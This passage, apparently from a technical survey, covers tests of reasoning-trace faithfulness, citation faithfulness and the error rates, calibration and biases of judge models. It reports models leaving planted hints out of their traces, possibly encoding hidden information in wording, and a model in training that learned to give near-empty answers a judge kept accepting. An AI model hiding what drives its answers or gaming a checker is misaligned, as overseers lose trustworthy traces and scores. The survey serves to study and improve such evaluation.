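By this standard, 49.7% of the responses were unfaithful, but that doesn't mean half the answers were independent of the reasoning. Most of the unfaithful responses failed the second condition, for example because the model dropped the planted argument without comment. Under a literal reading of the third condition, a response is also unfaithful if the model openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

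The test therefore partly measures how easily a model can be misled. Qwen3-32B scored 73% and GPT-OSS-120B 27%, but GPT-OSS-120B often failed the test at the point where its own reasoning took over from the planted argument. Some of those failures may be silent corrections, in which the answer no longer follows from the trace. That is bad for anyone reading the trace, but many users would prefer it to a wrong answer. Scores were lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%), and highest in legal problems (70%), where more than one argument can be defended.

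Han and colleagues could not run the same test reliably on closed models, whose developers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. When they pasted the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. As a result, there is little evidence of this kind about the strongest current models.

### Paraphrasing the trace

Rewording a trace tests whether the answer depends on the trace's meaning or its exact wording. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in the wording that a human reader won't notice. If the answer changes when another model paraphrases the trace, the original wording may have carried hidden information, or the paraphrase may have lost a number or a condition.

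If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded, the exact wording probably didn't matter. But the answer would also stay the same if it didn't depend on the reasoning at all, so this test is useful only alongside tests that truncate the reasoning or insert errors into it. Results for current models are hard to find.

### Planting a hint

The hint test changes the question and leaves the trace unedited. The tester asks a question once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the trace has probably left out something that affected the answer. A mention shows only that the trace includes that one influence, and the rest of the reasoning may still have played no part in the answer.

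Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions in early 2026. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer after seeing a hint, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the reasoning traces as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted little of the difference.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same traces in two other ways. A keyword search alone gave 74.4%. Adding a vote by three judge models on the traces the search didn't match gave 82.6%. The next table compares this two-stage method with Claude Sonnet 4.

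| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, two-stage method | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 97% | 54% |
| You chose this answer before | 650 | 69% | 36% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 81% | 78% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88% | 79% |

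The methods' results differ most for the expert hint because traces often mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The keyword search counts any mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer relied on the hint. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the two-stage method (98.9%) and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts (68.3%).

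The apparent improvement since 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 75% in Young's when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. But Young's study used more explicit hints and more lenient judging, and the model may have changed.

Some traces that leave out the hint may be accurate, because a model that is nearly undecided between two options can switch after any small change to the prompt. Young's weakest manipulation, which only reordered the options, produced the target answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If that many switches happened by chance under every hint, they would make up 29% of the "you chose this before" cases but only 6% of the stolen-key cases. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate for the "you chose this before" hint from 36% to about 50%, still the lowest of the five.

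A reader who sees only the final response is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### What rewarding only the answer does to the trace

Many developers train models by rewarding correct final answers and ignoring the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used two measures to track how this training affects reasoning traces.

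Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a form of truncation test. The researchers cut the trace after each token (a word or part of a word) and measure how likely the model is to give its final answer at that point:

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, CIR is about 0.53 if the jump comes at the end of the trace and 0.27 if it comes halfway through. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0.

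Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of traces for which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a trace may contain everything needed to determine the answer even though the model answered directly from the question. Such a trace would have a high SR and a low CIR. Neither measure shows which steps mattered, a limitation that *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes in whole-trace tests generally.

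Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, even though answers generally became more accurate. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's trace for a number puzzle read only "reasoning process here" by the end of training, a phrase that also appears in the prompt's template.

A model can use its reasoning and still have a low CIR. If it finds its answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it, it would score only about 0.05. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this version was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the version that reasoned. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. So the model seems to have stopped using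 its traces mainly where it didn't need them.

The two measures, CIR and SR, rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

Two changes to the training helped. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained a model to imitate a few traces written by o3-mini, then rewarded correct answers as before. These are the approximate scores at the end:

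| Traces imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The other change, adding CIR or SR to the reward, needed no example traces and left accuracy about the same. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to exploit a quirk of one formula. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring.

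All the models they trained had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest kept a high SR on more tasks. Han and colleagues found that training had a similar effect in two other families of 7-billion-parameter models. Adding reinforcement learning after training on examples lowered the share of faithful responses from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other.

### Citations attached after the answer

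A citation can support a claim without having informed it, as in the Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues. They devised an experiment to detect this, and Khan and Bhuyan repeated it in September 2026 with an added control:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The tester copies four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage that the answer didn't cite.
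3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

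For Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In the main experiment, the citation never moved in a control test without the planted words, so the planted words explain the whole effect.

The control mattered more in a variant that planted the words in a passage the answer already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without them, it did so every time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited.

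Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. When a citation moves to the altered passage, it shows that matching words can affect what the model cites, but the model may still have used the original passage the first time. Even if the citation stays put, the model may have answered from memory and then picked the passage that fitted best. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite the altered one, since it does contain the planted words.

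They also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. But it gave the agents fixed passages, and they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

For agents that do search, a log like the ones scored by Flynt can show that an agent opened a page only after writing the claim that cites it. If the agent opened the page earlier, the log can't show whether the agent used what it read.

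## Measuring the checker's own errors and setting a threshold

A test for planted hints, like a citation score or a proof grade, usually ends with a judge model's verdict. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how often the judge is wrong about that kind of answer. A developer can find out in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers the checker will judge in real use.
2. Have experts label each item without seeing the checker's verdict. In the TREC comparison, assessors agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they saw its grades first.
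3. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately, and give an interval for each rate.
4. Repeat this for every system in a comparison, because the checker may be stricter with one than with another.

Bad items are often scarce. If 5% of claims are bad, a sample of 400 labeled claims will include only about 20 bad ones. If the checker accepts 10 of those 20, its actual false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Labeling more bad items would narrow that range, but taking them only from answers the checker has flagged would leave out the errors it missed.

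### The judges behind FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is a public benchmark from Google that tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 human-written requests. Version 2 (Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) kept the requests and changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A model's score is the average share of its answers that the two judges pass, minus a deduction for evasive answers.

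Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had labelled. They published only percentages, but the only counts that fit them are 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones. The table shows the two judges they chose, two alternatives and a program that accepts every answer.

| Judge | Good answers rejected (of 252) | Bad answers accepted (of 68) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
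| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt (chosen) | 42 (17%) | 35 (51%) | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, new prompt (chosen) | 69 (27%) | 22 (32%) | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 18 (7%) | 49 (72%) | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 3 (1%) | 58 (85%) | 80.9% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 68 (100%) | 78.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts half of the bad answers and still has an accuracy of 76%, because 79% of the answers are good. About 66 of those 76 percentage points come from good answers and only 10 from bad ones. The most accurate judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is nearly useless for finding ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing judges on macro-F1, and so picked two that are less accurate than a program that accepts every answer, which would score 79%. The two judges' kappas are still low, at about 0.31 and 0.32.

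The new judges accepted fewer bad answers than the three judges from the first version, which accepted 48, 49 and 58 of the 68 bad answers in the same set of 320. But 68 is too small a sample to measure the error rates precisely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false acceptance rate could plausibly be between 40% and 63%, and GPT-5's between 22% and 44%.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge's observed pass rate combines the good answers it accepts with the bad ones it accepts by mistake:

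observed rate = true rate × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance) ÷ (1 − false acceptance − false rejection)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. The two FACTS judges average 41.9% false acceptance and 22.0% false rejection, so the denominator is 0.361. An observed acceptance rate of 69.0% then becomes (0.690 − 0.419) ÷ 0.361, or about 75%.

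| Model | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | −16% |

With these error rates, a raw score is right only if the true rate is about 66%. The judges understate better systems and overstate worse ones. Dividing by 0.361 also makes every gap between models 2.8 times as large, and it magnifies the uncertainty too. Lee and colleagues give this variance for the corrected score:

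variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − T)² × A(1 − A)/b + T² × R(1 − R)/g] ÷ (1 − A − R)²

Here p is the observed rate over n answers, T the corrected rate, A the false acceptance rate measured on b bad items, and R the false rejection rate measured on g good items. The published margin for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.1 points either way, calculated as if the judges made no errors. For its corrected score, the formula gives a margin of 11 to 14 points, depending on how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

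The formula also shows which labels to collect. For a weak system, most of the uncertainty comes from the bad items, and for a strong one it usually comes from the good items. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

A more accurate judge needs much less correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, so the correction divides differences by 0.84, which enlarges them by only about a fifth.

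### How a corrected score can fall below zero

A true rate of −16% is impossible, so something in the calculation must be wrong. If the judges accept 41.9% of bad answers, even a system that never gave a grounded answer should score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2%.

The minus sign could be due to chance because the sample of bad answers is small, but the upper end of o3's interval would still be only about 11% to 22%.

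Another is the rule on evasive answers, such as the vague reply about wind energy. The benchmark counts them as inaccurate even if every word is grounded. The first version disqualified an answer only if all three judges agreed it was evasive, and Jacovi and colleagues report that the rule lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The correction should use the pass rate before this deduction, but the leaderboard shows the score after it. Adding back five points would raise Gemini 3 Pro's corrected score from 75% to 89% and leave o3's at −2%.

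The remaining and probably most important explanation is that the judges' error rates differ between systems. The judges may have been much better at spotting ungrounded answers from o3 than those in the test set. The first version's judges had error rates that varied widely between test sets, accepting 32% to 56% of the bad answers in the original set and 71% to 85% of those in the newer one, apparently with the same prompts. Jacovi and colleagues also found that models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers, and both current judges appear on the leaderboard they help to score.

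Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much damage a shared correction can do. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
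| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The shared correction picks the wrong winner by a wide margin and with apparent certainty. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's Youden's J (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removes most of the bias, but dividing by a number as small as 0.09 makes the interval too wide to be useful.

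PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference) starts with an estimate from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people label 200 of a model's answers and find 70% of them good. The judge passes 76% of those 200 and 80% of 5,000 others. PPI++ adds a fraction of that four-point difference to the human figure, so if the fraction is one half, the estimate is 72%. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, which brings the estimate closer to the human figure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that significance tests corrected in this way keep false alarms close to the intended 5% in simulations with several kinds of judge bias.

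Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, a difference that can bias PPI++. But that advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and in Fiedler's biology test they didn't. His advice to label answers from both systems seems safer when comparing two. Anyone who can't do that should at least avoid drawing strong conclusions from small gaps. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a judge's errors can preserve, inflate or reverse the gap between two systems, and that the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which.

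### When unsupported claims are rare

Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported, and a checker has the same error rates as Gemini 2.5 Flash. (FACTS measured those rates on whole answers, so this is only an illustration.)

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 158 | 792 | 950 |
| Total | 182 | 818 | 1,000 |

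An editor who checks all 182 flags will find 24 real problems, or about one in every eight flags. The other 26 unsupported claims are among the 818 that passed, so 3.2% of the accepted claims are unsupported, compared with 5% before checking. A checker with GPT-5's error rates would catch about 34 of the 50 unsupported claims but would flag 294 claims in total.

The false rejection rate matters most here because it applies to the 950 supported claims. For half of the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the checker could reject only about 2.5% of those claims. Both FACTS judges and the eight judges in the citation test by Leung and colleagues had far higher false rejection rates.

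A checker can also raise no flags. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions, recognised only about a fifth of the fault patterns, and in one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. The correction formula can't help with such a batch because there are no flags to scale up. Only human labels can show how many faults the judge missed.

### What a confidence score is worth

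Many checkers return a probability with each verdict. The probabilities are calibrated if verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To test this, a developer groups the verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B in 490 pairs. In the group of pairs where the judge's probabilities averaged 88%, A was better 76% of the time. In the group where they averaged 69%, A was better 46% of the time. Across all groups, the average gap between the judge's probability and the actual rate was 12 points. The average gap was 27 points for probabilities taken from the model's internal scores for its next word.

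A useful confidence score must be calibrated, and it must also be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A program that accepted every answer in the FACTS test set with 79% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because 79% of the answers are good, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the bad ones.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) measured both properties for recent models. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. The table gives the share of each judge's mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. In both benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers, and JudgeBench has the harder questions.

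| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If a developer sent only verdicts below 90% confidence for review, more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes would go unreviewed. Confident verdicts can still be right most of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right on at least 96% of its confident verdicts in both tests.

The checkers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in a test on 200 general answers with no reference text. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on 56% of the answers, with an average confidence of 96%. JEV matched them on 53.5%, with an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

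Temperature scaling is a common way to correct miscalibrated scores. It uses a single fitted number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. When Li and colleagues fitted it on small labelled sets and tested it on new items, JEV's probabilities improved on one benchmark and got worse on two. A developer should therefore check any such adjustment on fresh data from the same task.

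### Choosing a threshold from the cost of mistakes

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the calibrated probability that a claim is supported. Suppose publishing an unsupported claim costs $20, deleting a supported one costs $2, and having a person check a claim costs $1. For simplicity, assume the person is always right.

- Accepting the claim has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p).
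- Rejecting it has an expected cost of 2 × p.
- Sending it to a person costs 1.

Accepting a claim has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.95, and rejecting it has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.50. Claims in between should go to a person. Without a reviewer, the developer should accept claims with p above 20 ÷ 22, or about 0.91. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tests whether language models follow this kind of rule when deciding whether to act or ask for help.

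These cut-offs work only if the probabilities are calibrated, which they often aren't. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026), a study of automated marking, found that GPT-OSS-120B's stated confidence was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 and fell below 0.6 in fewer than 1% of cases. A developer who sent only verdicts with confidence below 0.5 to a human reviewer would send almost none. Ferrer et al. recommend setting the threshold relative to the scores a model actually gives.

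A developer can also skip the probabilities and use labelled examples to set the threshold at a confidence level above which the judge's error rate is acceptably low. A small sample can easily mislead. If the judge makes 3 mistakes in 100 confident verdicts, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%. The methods that *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) builds on therefore use this kind of upper limit to choose the threshold.

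Li and colleagues tested a similar precaution in a system that accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labels, choosing the confidence threshold from the observed accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it from a cautious lower limit on accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%.

With a threshold fixed in advance, the combination sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, for 41% of the price. On two harder sets, the combination had to send 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, and saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues escalated to a stronger model, but the same method should work with a human reviewer. On sets as hard as those two, the reviewer would have to read about three quarters of the pairs.

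### Why several judges can share a mistake

Disagreement between judges can also identify uncertain cases, but it misses any mistake that all the judges make, as happened with the unanimous panel in Grayzel's test on proofs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven developers. They judged whether one sentence entails another in 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

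effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

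All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on nearly all the pairs they agreed on. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. If 55 of 100 people choose one label, a judge that chooses the other isn't clearly wrong. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier. But the panel was worth only two votes on RewardBench as well, which is a quite different task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

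Escalation has the same problem in Li and colleagues' data. JEV was completely confident about 2,332 items, and GPT-6 Astra was right or wrong on the same ones, with two exceptions. Both were wrong on about 50 according to the benchmarks' labels, though some of those labels are probably wrong. Asking GPT-6 Astra for a second opinion would have caught almost none of these errors. A developer should therefore also have people check a small random sample of the confident and unanimous verdicts.

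### Planting errors of known severity

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers damage good answers and check whether the scores fall. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), using 100 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, a language model paraphrased the correct answer and then changed more of its facts over four stages. In an answer about American independence, the model changed the date of the Declaration to 5 August 1776, then to 5 August 1781, and by the last stage it had replaced Britain with Spain as the country the colonies broke away from.

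Several checkers scored all 500 answers, and the scores were correlated with the level of damage. A perfect result would be −1, meaning the score falls in a straight line as the damage increases.

| Checker | Correlation |
|---|---|
| RAGAS (splits answers into claims), with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 |
| Claim splitting by Llama 3.3 70B, then an entailment classifier | −0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge of the whole answer | −0.74 |
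| Five other judge models | −0.62 to −0.74 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that checkers which split answers into claims track errors more reliably than judge models do. The two versions using Llama 3.3 70B support this, because the model did better when it only had to split the text.

However, the correlation favours checkers that give partial credit. A flawless pass/fail checker would give 1 to the undamaged answer and 0 to the other four, for a correlation of only −0.71, so the judges' lower figures don't prove that they missed errors. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and include no strong recent judge.

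Planting errors is an easy way to identify whether a checker barely reacts to false statements, or to compare two versions of the same checker. It doesn't give error rates for real use, because a model's natural mistakes may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. This test also didn't include harmless edits, so it can't show whether a checker rejects good answers.

### Labels that follow the reference instead of the truth

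Another way to reduce the need for expert labelling is to have a program make the gold labels. Many benchmarks for hallucination detectors do this by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. In October 2026, Valjakka and colleagues tested such labels on 900 answers from three small models. A human annotator had judged whether each answer was true, using outside sources where necessary, and found 499 acceptable and 401 hallucinated. A second annotator relabelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of 0.81.

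The judges labelled the answers under several prompts, and the table compares two of them. Under one, the judges checked whether the reference supported everything in the answer, and under the other, whether the answer was factually correct.

| Labeller | True answers rejected, support prompt → truth prompt | Hallucinations accepted, support prompt → truth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
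| GPT-5-mini | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| Entailment classifier | 94% (no prompt) | 1% (no prompt) |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the true answers and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 17%. GPT-5.4 may have applied the instruction more literally, but the study didn't establish why the two models differed. Many of the wrong rejections seem to be due to true details that the reference lacks, as in the Canberra example. When the researchers removed the extra details from answers, the share of true answers rejected fell from 53% to 23%.

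A detector tested on such labels could lose points for correctly recognising a true answer, or gain them for flagging any answer that contains more than the reference. Its score would then partly measure how well it detects long answers. Valjakka and colleagues used short references and answers from fairly weak models, so the size of the problem may differ elsewhere. Their remedy, which takes little work, is to state which property the labels should measure, write the prompt to match, and check the labels against a small human-labelled set.

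Benchmarks that supply their own hallucinated answers can have wrong labels too. Li and colleagues took 240 answers from HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, and had a person review those where JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and in 24 of those the evidence didn't support the label. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 87% to 98%. The 98% may be slightly too high, because the reviewer checked few of the labels that both judges agreed with.

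## Finding what fools the checker, and training models against it

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from 2024, checks answers against an answer key. On ordinary answers, the model agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.88). But it also accepted 67% of "answers" that were only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

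The kappa reflects ordinary mistakes in judging genuine attempts to answer. The 67% reflects mistakes triggered by features that make an answer more likely to be accepted without making it better. Typical answers contain few such features, so a checker tested on them can have low measured error rates even if it has this weakness. The weakness matters even when nobody is cheating, because a model in training tends to repeat whatever earns a reward.

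### Empty answers that pass

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses shrank to a few words with no solution in them, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested ten responses like these on a range of judges, using five sets of questions and giving the judges each question and its reference answer.

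| Judge | Kappa with people, ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 67% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 13% | 31% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 3% |

OpenAI's o1 accepted 6% on average and 37% in the worst case, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12% on average and 58% in the worst case. All these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do much better.

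Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Letting the judge reason first and take five votes reduced the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt worked better for mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

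Training was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost no empty answers and was as accurate as before on ordinary ones. None of the ten test responses appeared in its training data, so it had not just memorized which phrases to reject.

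### Tone, length, authority and familiar style

Features of real answers can also sway a judge, though the effect is usually smaller. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve bias tests on judges including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges have therefore not clearly become harder to sway since 2024.

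One of the tests adds an appeal to authority to an answer. With a five-point margin for bias, the appeal affected three of the five 2026 judges. When it was attached to the better of two answers, it affected all five, but some may have marked the answer down because of it, so the result doesn't show that citing an authority always helps.

Length bias is harder to test because lengthening an answer also changes its content. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges and none in the fourth, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a judge may be reacting to the quality of the filler rather than to the length. If a score counts claims, padding an answer with trivial truths can raise the score even when the judge's verdict on every claim is right.

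Many studies also report that judges favour their own model's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the order of the answers nor telling the judges which model wrote each one accounted for the effect.

A model may favour its own answers for reasons other than their familiar style. If it has learned a false medical claim, for example, it will tend both to write the claim and to approve it later. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to remove this kind of effect by comparing each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for answers from similarly capable models. On a set of mathematics problems, average self-preference fell by 99%, although Qwen2.5-72B still had a 20% preference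 for its own answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, self-preference remained significant for seven of the eleven models. So the bias seems to be real, but smaller than simple comparisons suggest. Using a judge from another developer avoids the most direct form of this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour related models, so a different model from the same developer may not be enough.

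### Rewriting answers whose correct verdict is known

A developer can look for these faults without human labels by rewriting answers in ways known to either keep or change their meaning, then checking whether the verdict changes only when the meaning does. If the answer key gives the lighthouse's years of service as 65, the checker should accept "65." with a full stop and reject "66". The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates such tests for judge models, using paraphrases, layout changes, and rewrites that clearly break the rubric.

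In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied the method to four widely used programs that check mathematical answers against an answer key. She used 43 kinds of rewrite and collected 307,420 verdicts.

| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Answers off by one accepted, from 10,000 up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |
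| Three-stage numerical and symbolic checker | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |

In Math-Verify's default setting, 93% of its wrong rejections came from trivial formatting differences in spaces, line breaks or punctuation. The three-stage checker accepted every correct rewrite it could read, but it returned no verdict on one in eight.

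That checker also wrongly accepts every answer that is off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejects every such answer when the correct number is smaller. Its overall acceptance rate of 16% for off-by-one answers hides this difference and mostly reflects how many large numbers Xin happened to include.

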